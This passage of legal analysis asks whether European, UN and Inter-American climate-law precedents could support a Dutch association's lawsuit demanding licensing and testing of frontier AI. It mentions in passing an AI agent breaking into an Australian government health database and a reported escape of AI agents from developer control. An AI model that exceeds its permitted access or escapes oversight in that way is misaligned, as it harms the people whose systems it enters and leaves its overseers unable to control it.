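The European Court of Human Rights explained that the harm in earlier environmental cases came from a specific source. Judges could usually tell who was exposed, whether it had hurt them and what the authorities could have done about it locally. Climate change results from the combined emissions of countless sources. Carbon dioxide is not toxic at ordinary concentrations, but it causes warming, which leads to extreme weather and then to floods and fires. Nobody can predict exactly when or where these will occur.

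The judges added that most emissions come from basic activities such as farming, transport and housing, not from activities anyone would label dangerous. To solve the problem, a state therefore has to transform large parts of the economy rather than regulate a few installations. It also has to decide how to divide the burden, including between people alive now and later generations. Later generations will probably suffer most, yet they have no say in today's decisions. The Court thought this made short-term interests more likely to prevail, and saw that as a further reason for judges to review climate policy.

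The court concluded that applying its existing environmental case law directly would be "neither adequate nor appropriate". It would draw partly on the older cases but develop an approach tailored to climate change.

The science and the treaties made this step easier. Neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments challenged the IPCC's findings. European states had also joined the climate treaties voluntarily, and the Court said it could not ignore the resulting consensus. As in *Urgenda*, the defendant could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries. The applicants had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better Swiss policy would have prevented it.

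*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* argues that the judgment's striking innovations were this approach to causation and the decision to let the association bring a complaint. Switzerland's emissions cuts alone could not have made much difference to the applicants. According to the paper, the rest of the judgment is consistent with the Court's older environmental cases.

Commentators call this special treatment climate exceptionalism, the idea that climate change differs enough from other dangers to need its own legal rules.

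### Climate only, or any collective and irreversible harm?

On a narrow reading, the new rules apply only to climate change. Much of the judgment's wording supports this reading, since the Court repeatedly limited its statements to "the climate-change context". *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change* (Abel, 2025) likewise describes a novel interpretation of the Convention made specifically for climate change. If this reading is right, anyone who complains to the Court about AI must meet the ordinary victim requirement.

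On a broader reading, climate change was just the first example of a harm that threatens everybody, may be irreversible and leaves no individual well placed to complain. The judgment gives this reading some support too, because two of the Court's reasons for admitting associations are not specific to climate change. The first came from *Gorraiz Lizarraga v. Spain* (2004), a case about a dam, in which the Court said that when people face very complex administrative decisions, joining an association may be their only effective way to defend their interests. The second came from the *Câmpeanu* case about the Romanian psychiatric patient, which allows someone else to complain for a victim if there are "special considerations".

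Winter (2024), in *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights*, presents the judgment as a development of existing case law, based on the doctrine that judges must interpret the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. Winter was counsel for organisations that intervened in the case. If he is right that the Court relied on this doctrine, it could do so again for a new technology.

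Darian Pavli, a judge of the Strasbourg Court, defends the rules in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He compares them to class actions, which many legal systems allow when a harm is spread thinly across many people, as in consumer and data protection law. That comparison would help a claimant in an AI case. But Pavli also calls climate change a "unique challenge" that requires unusual solutions, so his article does not settle whether the rules could extend to AI.

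### The Italian associations

The European Court of Human Rights did not extend its special climate rules in *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste around Naples. Five local environmental associations had complained alongside residents and relatives of deceased residents. *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) reports that the Court refused to hear the associations because their members could complain for themselves, as some had done, and because the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change". The judgment's official summary states that the *KlimaSeniorinnen* criteria did not apply.

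This was a demanding test of the broader reading, because the pollution, like climate change, had many sources and victims and could harm several generations. Judge Serghides thought the similarities were strong enough to apply the climate rules. Judge Krenc also found the distinction between victims of pollution and victims of climate change artificial, but he agreed with the result because the residents could bring their own complaints. *Not a Leg to Stand On* (Opinio Juris, 2025) criticizes the distinction as unnecessary.

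ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) reads the ruling as limiting the lenient rules for associations to climate change. That is the natural interpretation, though the Court did not rule out other exceptions. As ClientEarth's *Victim or not* reports, the judges said they could see no other "special considerations" that would justify hearing the associations. They probably would not have looked for any if climate change were the only possible exception. But they did not explain what else might qualify, so an association suing over AI would have to guess.

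The Court was more willing to use other parts of *KlimaSeniorinnen* outside climate cases. It used that judgment's definitions to decide whether the Italian residents faced a real and imminent risk. The special rules for climate change therefore seem to concern mainly who may complain, and much less what counts as a risk.

### Judge Eicke's objections

Judge Eicke thought the Court should not have created the exception even for climate change. He pointed out that Article 34 of the Convention allows an organisation to complain only if it claims to be a victim itself. In his view, the lenient conditions for associations allowed the kind of public-interest complaint that the majority said it was excluding. Abel agrees, and finds it strange that a court known for empowering individuals makes complaints fairly easy for associations and almost impossible for individuals.

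Eicke also listed the few situations in which the Court already lets people complain about a future violation, such as when a state wants to deport them to a country where they may face torture, or when they must change their behaviour or risk prosecution. He contrasted these with the case of Noël Narvii Tauira and eighteen others, who complained in 1995 about France's decision to resume nuclear tests in the Pacific. They submitted scientific reports and evidence from past tests, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected their case because they had not shown that damage was probable enough. The Dutch State would certainly cite this decision. The case, like a complaint about AI, concerned a grave danger whose probability was in dispute. The applicants were also in a stronger position than AI complainants would be, because France was carrying out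 the tests itself.

He also doubted that judges could assess complicated policies. A United Nations team that reviewed one year of Swiss emissions data had 21 experts in six specialist areas, and the Court has no comparable team. This objection is stronger for AI, because AI experts, unlike emissions experts, don't agree on what to measure.

Eicke made one concession that the association could use. He accepted that the Court might relax its rules if no individual was ever likely to satisfy them, and he thought this was true of complaints that a state was doing too little to cut emissions. But he objected that the majority had not relied on this reasoning. It had rejected the four Swiss women's complaints because their evidence was too thin, which implied that someone with better evidence could succeed.

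Nobody could satisfy the ordinary victim requirement in a complaint about loss of control over AI, so the association could argue that its case fits Eicke's exception. Krenc's reasoning also supports this argument, because the association's members, unlike the Italian residents, would have no alternative. Pavli defends strict rules for individuals, provided that another route to a court remains open.

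The Court's special rules for climate change are hard to extend to AI because individuals would fail for a different reason. Climate change is a proven harm that affects nearly everyone, so it is hard for one person to show that they are especially affected. In an AI case, individuals would fail mainly because they cannot prove that the catastrophe is likely. If an association could bring a complaint whenever a danger was too speculative for any individual to do so, weak evidence would become an advantage, which the Court would not accept. The association would first have to prove a serious danger to the population as a whole, and only then argue that nobody else could bring the case.

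### How AI compares with climate change

The association's case is weakest on scientific agreement. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights took it as fact that climate change exists and threatens people's rights, that states know this and can do something effective about it, that the risks would be lower if warming stayed within 1.5 degrees, and that current efforts are not enough. The association could easily use the Bletchley Declaration to prove that the State knows of a possible danger from AI, but the other points would be harder to prove, and AI has no equivalent of the 1.5-degree limit.

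The claim is also weaker because AI lacks treaty goals. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, requires the states that join it to assess and manage risks to human rights. It does not set a maximum level of catastrophic risk or specify what each country must contribute. The association could cite it in support of a duty to assess AI risks, but not in place of the Paris Agreement's role in climate cases.

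The Court also relied on evidence that climate change had already increased illness and death, especially among vulnerable people. The association has no comparable evidence about frontier AI, which weakens its case. Even if AI had already injured people, the Court would have little reason to create new rules, because those people could complain under the ordinary ones.

Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could test each model before release. In this respect AI is more like a chemical plant than like climate change, which weakens the case for special rules but strengthens the argument from the older duty to license and supervise dangerous activities. In the case brought by the Portuguese children, the Court refused to hold 32 other countries responsible for emissions that affected people in Portugal, partly because emissions come from basic human activities, so such responsibility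 would have no limit. That reason would apply less to frontier AI, because training a frontier model is not a basic human activity.

AI nevertheless only partly fits the older cases, because judges could often identify the source of the danger but not the people at risk. The association could argue that the Court should apply its older case law to the developers and its climate rules to the potential victims. This is probably the best argument for an extension, though in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court refused to combine the two sets of rules even for pollution that was widespread and hard to trace.

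The European Court of Human Rights gave the risk of irreversible harm as one reason to let associations act before it was too late. This reasoning helps the association in an AI case, because the release of dangerous model weights is also irreversible. However, the argument about later generations is weaker for AI than for climate change. People who might die in an AI catastrophe within the next ten years can vote now, so they don't need a court to represent them in the way that people born in 2080 might. The argument is somewhat stronger if the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but those outcomes are also the hardest to prove.

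The benefits that regulation would sacrifice depend on what the association asks for. A testing requirement would directly burden only a few developers, whereas cutting emissions affects how almost everyone travels, eats and heats their home. This difference helps the association. But a household that replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump can still be warm, while a patient may have no substitute for a drug that a delayed AI system would have discovered. If licences took years to obtain, or if the association asked for a halt to development, the comparison with climate change would weaken its case. The State could then also quote *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), where the Court said that how best to regulate nuclear power was a policy decision for each state.

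### What to plead under the narrow reading

The narrow reading fits the texts better. The Court tied its rule on associations to climate science and climate treaties, and it declined to apply the rule to a similar environmental disaster. An AI claim has less science and weaker treaties behind it than the Italian associations had. The association could still argue, as a secondary point, that the absence of any other possible complainant is a "special consideration", but its case should not depend on winning that argument.

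An association should have individual members bring its main complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in their own names, while it pays for lawyers and experts. The members should complain only about misuse, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, so that they could rely on the ordinary duty to regulate dangerous activities. The court confirmed in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that this duty covers the risks inherent in an activity as well as the harm it has already done. That principle is older than the court's special rules for climate change.

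The members might also benefit from the rule that people who live with pollution need not prove that it damaged their own health, for which Völkerrechtsblog cites several Italian cases. But residents still have to show that they were exposed to it. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court accepted people who lived in municipalities on the government's list of affected areas and rejected those who lived just outside, even though the list was incomplete. Sefkow-Werner criticises the Court for relying so heavily on the same authorities it was condemning for failing to investigate.

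The association should therefore look for an official Dutch document that serves the same purpose, such as a risk assessment that names the hospitals most vulnerable to cyberattack. A dialysis patient at one of those hospitals would have a much better claim than a member worried about AI in general. If the State has never made such an assessment, the members could complain about that failure, but would find it harder to prove that they are the people at risk.

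Claimants in AI suits should rely on Article 8 as well as Article 2. Bernasconi (2025), in *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato*, warns that a later judgment has significantly limited what *Cannavacciuolo* added on the right to life.

A complaint about access to information would depend least on the climate rules. Even Judge Eicke thought the Court might, "at a push", have found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by denying people access to a court and to the information they needed to take part in making climate policy. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court said that only people living near a dangerous activity, not associations, can claim a right to be told about its risks. The dialysis patient would have to argue that depending on a vulnerable hospital is equivalent to living near a dangerous plant. If she won, the State might have to disclose what it knows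 about the threat to her hospital, but would not have to license AI models.

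## The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion and the duty to prevent harm abroad

Under the Convention, a state owes duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction. International law also requires it to stop activities on its territory from doing serious damage in other countries. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and advises United Nations bodies, held that this second duty covers climate change. If it covered AI as well, the United States and China would owe it to the rest of the world, and the Netherlands to its neighbours.

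Law students on a small Pacific island began the campaign for the opinion in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The government of Vanuatu took up their idea. On 29 March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are when a state's acts or omissions have caused significant harm. At the hearings in December 2024, 96 states and 11 international organisations gave their views (Torre-Schaub, *Can the International Court of Justice rise to the challenge*, 2025). The court answered in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), and all fourteen judges agreed on every conclusion.

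### What the judges held

The judges began with the climate treaties, which limit governments' freedom to decide their own climate policies. Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a national climate plan every five years. The plan must reflect its "highest possible ambition", and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. Each government must then make its best efforts to carry out its plan.

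Customary law adds a duty that binds even states outside those treaties. Every state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to the climate. This duty of due diligence requires a state to have laws and enforce them, assess the risks and sometimes consult other countries, and richer states have to do more.

Some governments objected that private companies produce the emissions and that a state is not responsible for what companies do. The judges replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. The opinion creates no direct duties for the companies, as Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) explains.

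A state can breach the duty without causing harm. A claimant that wants reparation, such as compensation, must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. Even without that proof, the state must stop the breach and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a state that has suffered no damage can demand that another state comply, though it cannot claim compensation for itself.

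Much of this would suit a claim about AI, which also concerns private companies and harm that has not happened yet. But the judges called the standard of care for climate change "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established". The risk of an AI catastrophe is still disputed, so a court would probably expect less of states. Mayer (2026) argues in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that the content of the customary duty remains unclear even for the climate.

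### From a smelter to the climate

The duty goes back to a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada went to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators held that a state may not let anyone use its territory to cause injury by fumes in another country, if the injury is serious and "established by clear and convincing evidence". A private company owned the smelter, and the arbitrators set limits on its emissions.

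*Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned naval mines, not pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

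In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court recognised that states' environmental duty also covers areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), it added that a state must assess an industrial project in advance if the project might do significant environmental damage across a border. Some governments still argued in the climate proceedings that the duty covered only direct damage by one country to another, like the Trail fumes. The court rejected this argument, relying on the 1996 opinion.

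The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the most detailed version of the duty in 2001. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm apply to lawful but dangerous activities, and even a low probability of disastrous harm is enough for them to apply. Under the articles, a government must require prior authorisation for such activities, have the risk assessed before it decides, and notify the countries that could be harmed. These requirements are very close to the licence that the association in the example claim wants. However, governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences".

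### Harm that does not pass through the environment

An engineered disease clearly has physical consequences, and the International Court of Justice has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". A state that let a company publish a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen might therefore breach its existing duty to prevent environmental harm. Its lawyers would argue that the terrorists caused the physical harm and the model only gave them information.

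A cyberattack fits less well, because it travels as data and may disable a hospital without polluting anything. Losing control of an AI system could lead to either kind of harm, depending on what the system did.

The case for extending the duty to harms from AI starts from *Corfu Channel*. On a broad reading, that judgment contains a general rule against letting one's territory become a source of harm to others, of which the environmental duty is one application. In 2025, when the Court summarised governments' arguments, it referred to a general no-harm principle from which it had derived the environmental duty. It also took part of its account of due diligence from a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. It would also be strange if a state had to restrain a factory that poisoned a river abroad but could ignore a company whose software shut down a foreign hospital.

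Writers on AI agents have adopted this reading with some caution. According to an article in Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop such agents on their territory. On this view, the duty also protects companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. A paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI likewise lists preventing cross-border harm among governments' existing duties when they regulate AI agents.

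The opposing argument is that customary international law depends on what states do and what they accept as law. In the genocide case, a treaty created the duty to prevent, and due diligence was only the standard for judging whether Serbia had complied. UN members have agreed, but only as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others launch unlawful cyber operations from their territory. Britain and Israel are among the states that doubt there is a binding rule. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) links the mainly national focus of AI regulation to governments' wish to keep control over new technologies. Regulation with that focus and motive is poor evidence of a customary duty towards foreigners.

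The Dutch government, however, reads the duty to prevent harm abroad as extending beyond the environment. In 2019 its foreign minister told parliament that the Netherlands regards due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation, while acknowledging that other countries disagree. The association should quote this statement, because the State would find it awkward to argue before a Dutch judge that the duty covers only environmental harm.

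Even so, a duty based on *Corfu Channel* would demand much less than the environmental one. It applies when a state knows what is happening on its territory, whereas the environmental duty requires a state to look for risks beforehand. The agent that got into an Australian government database of health statistics illustrates the difference. It was OpenAI's, as Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If Australia complained to the United States, Washington could answer that it had not known what the agent was doing. Under the environmental version that would be a weak defence, since the United States should have assessed the risk and regulated the developer in advance. (Australia would also have to show significant harm, and access to statistics may not be enough.)

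A court would probably accept that a state must act once it knows a dangerous attack is coming from its territory. It is much less likely to find that customary law already requires states to license and test AI models. A duty that begins only when the state knows of the danger is least useful for loss of control, because a government that learns an AI system has escaped may already be unable to stop it.

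### Citing the opinion in a Dutch court

The association cannot sue on the customary duty alone. The International Court of Justice observed that individuals can hold a state responsible only if a treaty or another legal instrument entitles them to. The association would therefore keep its existing legal basis and cite the opinion to show what a careful government does. The Bonaire judges used the opinion similarly to assess Dutch climate targets. Climate lawyers have prepared for more such cases, and ClientEarth's *ICJ AO Litigation Notes Digest* (2026) has a chapter on suits over government policy.

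Parts of the opinion would apply to AI quite easily. The judges said that a risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm, so a very severe harm can call for action even if it is unlikely. They also said that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to judge a danger, which supports the association's fallback request for an independent assessment. They accepted precaution as an integral part of due diligence, a firmer position than the court had taken in *Pulp Mills*. Druzin and colleagues could not cite the opinion because their paper appeared four months before it.

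The main difficulty is that the duty protects people abroad from activities in the Netherlands, while the association's members mostly fear activities in California. The duty could support requiring a licence to train frontier models on Dutch territory, but hardly any developer trains them there. It offers little support for licensing foreign models to protect Dutch users, so the association would have to rely on human rights for that.

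The Netherlands has more influence over AI through ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The government already controls exports of these machines. The International Court held that a state may be responsible for its policies on producing fossil fuels as well as burning them, and the association could argue by analogy that a state may also be responsible for its policies on supplying essential equipment for AI. But there are many steps between supplying a chip machine and a catastrophe, and an export ban would be a very different order from the one the association wants.

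The Court also said that states must co-operate in good faith to protect the environment, although they need not conclude new treaties. A similar duty for AI would help with foreign developers, because the association could ask the State to press for international testing standards. Dutch judges would be reluctant to grant such a request, as they usually leave foreign policy to the government.

The Dutch State has at least endorsed the opinion. The Netherlands belonged to the core group on whose behalf Vanuatu introduced a General Assembly resolution on it, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The resolution, adopted on 20 May 2026, called the opinion an "authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as quoted in IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion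 on climate change*. The vote was 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions, and allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The State had appealed against the Bonaire judgment the month before the vote.

The resolution is not binding, and its sponsors toned it down under pressure from major emitters, as The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticises the follow-up procedure for ruling out any assessment of whether states comply. In the example claim, the association could use the resolution to show that the Dutch government accepts the judges' account of due diligence, though the State would say it did so only for climate.

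### Asking for an opinion on AI

An opinion about AI itself would settle more. No government appears to have proposed one by early December 2026, but the procedure is well established:

1. A government has to sponsor the request. The association cannot make one, though it could lobby a government as the Pacific students did.
2. The sponsor drafts a legal question and looks for support. It cannot fully control how the judges will read the question. In the climate case Judge Yusuf complained that his colleagues had reformulated what the Assembly asked, as ESIL's *In a general manner* recounts.
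3. The General Assembly votes. A majority of the members voting for or against is normally enough, and abstentions do not count. In 2008 the request for an opinion on Kosovo's independence passed with 77 votes in favour, 6 against and 74 abstentions. Opponents could try to have the Assembly treat AI as an "important question", which would require two thirds.
4. The International Court invites governments to submit written statements and comment on each other's, holds hearings and gives its opinion. It can decline for compelling reasons, but it has never refused the General Assembly. In 1996 it did refuse the World Health Organization, because the legality of nuclear weapons lay outside that agency's remit.

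The Court delivered its climate opinion almost 28 months after the General Assembly requested it, and the request followed about four years of campaigning. At the same pace, a request adopted in spring 2027 would produce an opinion in summer 2029, when AI models might be very different. The Court can move faster if the Assembly asks it to. Its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory took seven months.

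The climate request passed without a vote and had more than 130 co-sponsors. A request on AI would meet more resistance, above all from the United States. When the Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, but a government that wants UN talks on AI may not want judges to rule on its responsibilities. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI and its governance dialogue (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026), although Russia had voted against the climate follow-up six months earlier.

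The votes would have to come mainly from countries without frontier developers, which have the most to gain from a duty that falls on others. They are interested in AI, since 128 of the 194 speakers in September's General Debate mentioned it. But some may fear that licensing would keep useful technology from them.

Opponents would tell the Court that the Assembly was asking it to make law. The Court itself said in the climate opinion that it cannot anticipate rules that lawmakers have not yet laid down. Governments would also dispute whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment, and which state would bear it. That might be the state where a company trained the model, the state whose data centres run it, or the state where somebody misused it. Governments would be especially unwilling to discuss military systems.

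In the climate case, the judges could rely on the IPCC for scientific evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has already reported on the July escape of OpenAI's agents, might eventually provide such evidence in AI cases, but it is still new.

A badly chosen question to the court could leave claimants worse off. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court split seven to seven on a statement that it could not decide whether a state may use them when its survival is at stake. If the court also found no clear rule on AI, the Dutch State would cite that in later cases. A safer question would be what care a state must take when it knows that companies on its territory are developing AI systems that could do serious harm abroad. The court might answer only that the state must assess the danger and warn other countries, but the association could then ask whether the Netherlands had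 done either.

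## The Inter-American Court's opinions on environment and climate

States owe each other the duty to prevent cross-border harm, so a Colombian injured by an American AI system would need her government to enforce it. In advisory opinions on the environment in 2017 and the climate emergency in 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights made a similar duty part of human rights law, which individuals can invoke themselves.

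The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies the 1969 American Convention on Human Rights. It hears cases only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction, but any member of the Organization of American States (OAS), which includes almost every country in the Americas, may ask it to interpret the Convention or another human rights treaty that applies in the region. The resulting opinions are only advisory. However, judges in countries that have joined the Convention must check national law against it, and the Court calls its opinions a "mandatory reference" for that task. A Dutch judge has no such duty but may find the opinions persuasive.

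### Jurisdiction through control of the source

Colombia asked for the first opinion in March 2016. It feared that large construction projects in the Caribbean would damage the sea its islanders depend on, and it wanted to know whether the islanders could hold another state responsible. The Cartagena Convention, a regional treaty, obliges governments to protect the Caribbean from pollution, and Colombia suggested that each of them might therefore owe human rights duties to everyone in the area the treaty covers.

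In *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected that suggestion. The judges said that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad only in exceptional circumstances, when it exercises authority or effective control over them. Courts had mostly found such control where soldiers occupied territory or held prisoners.

The judges then added a rule for cross-border damage. If it violates someone's rights, the victim counts as being under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage originated, provided that there is a causal link between the damage and the violation. They reasoned that this state controls the activity and can prevent the harm, so it need not control the victim or the place where the victim lives. The Strasbourg Court has refused to adopt this rule for climate change.

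The reasoning suits a frontier model that runs on its developer's servers. If someone used a model hosted in California to attack a hospital in Bogotá, the United States could make the company cut off access, but Colombia could not. The argument is weaker once a company has published the model's weights, because copies may be running in dozens of countries. A claimant would have to argue that the United States controlled the decision to publish. She would also have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack, and proving this is harder than tracing sediment to a building site.

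The Court wrote its rule for environmental damage, but one of its reasons would also cover a cyberattack. It said that activities in one country should not deprive another of the ability to protect the rights of its own people.

It is less clear whether the rule helps people who have not yet been harmed. The judges said that victims come under the jurisdiction of the state of origin "when transboundary damage occurs", but in the next paragraph they included "potential victims". A claimant trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to rely on the second phrase.

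### Precaution, assessment and cooperation

Under the 2017 opinion, states must also regulate and supervise dangerous activities to prevent environmental damage. They must require an environmental impact assessment, prepare a contingency plan, limit any damage that occurs and follow the precautionary principle. If a project could harm another country, the state must notify that country, consult it in good faith and exchange information with it.

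A government could apply most of this to AI by replacing the environmental assessment with tests of what a model can do. The duty to notify needs more adjustment. An assessment of a dam can identify the countries downstream. Tests of a model cannot show where somebody will misuse it, so the state would have to warn every country, probably by publishing the results. If some results would be useful to attackers, the state could send those to other governments in confidence.

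### Enhanced due diligence

Chile and Colombia requested the second opinion in January 2023. The Court received more than 260 written submissions, and it says that no earlier advisory procedure had drawn so many participants (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). It adopted the opinion in May 2025 and released it on 3 July.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) requires states to act on climate change with "enhanced due diligence". Ordinary due diligence already becomes stricter as the risk grows, but the judges set a higher standard for climate change because of the available information, the extreme gravity of its effects and the urgency of preventing irreparable harm. States must assess the risks in depth, take ambitious measures to avoid the worst scenarios and monitor whether those measures work. They must also use the best available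 science, supervise companies and account publicly for their actions. These duties may change as scientists make discoveries or identify new kinds of risk.

Hardly any of these requirements are specific to carbon dioxide, so a legislature could use them as an outline for an AI statute. Enhanced due diligence would be harder to justify for AI. An AI catastrophe would be at least as grave as the effects of climate change, but the judges also said that science had made climate harm largely predictable. A court would more likely apply ordinary due diligence to AI because its harms are harder to predict. That standard should be enough to support the Dutch association's fallback request for an independent assessment of the risks.

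The Court was inconsistent about how much risk triggers the duty. It first repeated the familiar test of a real and immediate risk. Three paragraphs later, it said that states must act once they should know of "the possibility" that private individuals "may create a risk of severe and irreversible damage". The possibility of a risk is a very low threshold, which existing evidence about frontier AI would probably meet. A defendant state would reply that the second passage is about the environment.

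### A right and a prohibition made for the climate

The Court also recognised a right to a healthy climate, which it derived from the right to a healthy environment it had already found in the American Convention. It held that each person has a right to live in a climate system free of dangerous human interference, and that present and future generations share a collective interest in preserving that system.

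Nobody can derive a right to safe AI in the same way, because the American Convention contains no general right to safe technology. The closest right is the right to science, which the Court discussed in the same opinion. But that right gives people access to the benefits of scientific progress, so a developer could cite it against a licensing system. A claimant would do better to rely on the rights to life and health, which need no adaptation.

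The most ambitious part of the opinion concerns irreversible environmental damage. The Court held that its prohibition is *jus cogens*, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The bans on genocide and slavery have this status. The argument runs as follows:

1. International law already protects the rights to life, health and personal integrity, partly through rules of this rank.
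2. Nobody can enjoy those rights if the ecosystems that support life collapse.
3. Judges must interpret legal obligations so that they achieve their purpose. If states cannot comply with a recognised obligation unless another one exists, the law must recognise the other one too.
4. The prohibition on destroying the conditions for life therefore has the same rank as the rights that depend on it.

The judges added that the prohibition rests on values shared by all humanity and does not conflict with existing law.

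If "human survival" replaced "ecosystems", the same argument could be used to prohibit any AI system that might cause extinction. It would also prohibit nuclear weapons, yet in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not agree that their use is always unlawful. Under the general law of treaties, a rule becomes *jus cogens* when the international community of states accepts it as one. The Inter-American Court described the recognition of its environmental rule as "emerging", which is a weak basis for calling the rule *jus cogens*. States have not accepted any similar rule for AI.

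The rule also concerns causing massive damage, and its examples include clearing primary forests and large-scale radioactive pollution. A company that trains a model has not yet caused such damage. If somebody used AI to design an organism that wiped out other species, the existing prohibition would cover it without any analogy.

### Regulating companies

The duties concerning business need the least rewriting to apply to frontier AI. States must make companies look for possible harm to people and the environment throughout their operations and supply chains, and prevent or repair it. Companies with riskier activities should face stricter rules, and parent companies may have to answer for the companies they control. The bodies supervising companies must be independent and have enough staff, money and technical skill. They or the courts must be able to stop unlawful activities. States should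 also discourage undue corporate influence on regulation. According to IGSD's *Highlights Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion on Climate Emergency* (2025), the judges agreed unanimously that states must put the necessary rules into national law.

For AI, a legislature would have to replace the details specific to climate. Developers could report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents instead of emissions. The Court wanted heavier duties for companies that had emitted the most in the past, but it would make more sense to scale AI developers' duties to what their current models can do.

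Part of this case law began outside environmental cases. The Court cited its 2020 judgment on a fireworks factory in Santo Antônio de Jesus, Brazil, where an explosion in 1998 killed sixty people, most of them women and girls. The factory had a permit, but the authorities had not inspected it, and the Court held Brazil responsible for failing to supervise a dangerous private business. The judgment is a better precedent for AI than the right to a healthy climate, and it shows that a licence achieves little if nobody checks what the holder does. However, the danger of gunpowder was well known, so the precedent is weaker for AI risks that are less well understood.

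### Science and information

The Court also explained how a state should recognise the best available science. The research should be up to date, use peer-reviewed methods and state its uncertainties and assumptions. Its data and models should be published, unless they are confidential, so that other researchers can verify and reproduce it.

A claimant could use these criteria to challenge a government that relies on developers' own safety tests. Outsiders often cannot repeat such tests, because the company controls the model and publishes only some of the results. But the criteria also make it harder for the claimant to argue extinction risk, because expert surveys on its probability report opinions and the event itself cannot be reproduced. Repeatable tests of whether a model helps people make a pathogen would meet the criteria much better, which is another reason to plead misuse first.

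States must also produce the information that people need to identify threats to their rights, and publish it in a form they can understand. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights mentions early warning systems and public databases. Applied to AI, this duty would support compulsory incident reporting, since a government cannot warn anyone about an escaped AI agent if the developer has not reported the escape. The Court also requires states to take account of Indigenous and traditional knowledge, but this has little bearing on testing AI models.

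### Complaints against the United States and Canada

The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it, and Canada has not signed it, so nobody can take either country to the Inter-American Court, although the United States is home to most of the leading Western AI developers. China is outside the inter-American system.

The United States and Canada belong to the Organization of American States (OAS), whose members adopted the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man in 1948. The Declaration protects life and health, among other rights. The Court regards it as binding on all OAS members and said they should all consider its climate opinion. The United States maintains that the Declaration is not legally binding.

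A person can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a separate body in Washington, over a breach of the Declaration, but must normally try the national courts first. The Commission can find a violation and recommend what the government should do, but it cannot send a case against the United States or Canada to the Court. In urgent cases it can ask a government to prevent irreparable harm while the petition is pending. The United States does not consider itself bound by these requests either.

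A petitioner does not have to live in the Americas. Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian held at Guantánamo Bay, petitioned the Commission in 2008, and it found in 2020 that the United States had violated his rights. A Dutch member of the association could also petition in her own name, but the association itself would need a partner organisation that an OAS member legally recognises. Ameziane was held by American soldiers, so her case would be much harder than his. She would have to persuade the Commission to apply the Court's rule on control of the source to the Declaration, and then to extend that rule from pollution to AI.

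The closest precedent on future harm is discouraging. In 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier and other Inuit petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, alleging that American greenhouse gas emissions were destroying their way of life. The Commission declined to process the petition the following year, saying it could not determine from the information provided whether the alleged facts could amount to a violation. The Court's two opinions would help a climate petitioner today, but an AI petitioner would still have less evidence than the Inuit, who could describe ice that was already melting.

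### Asking the Court about AI

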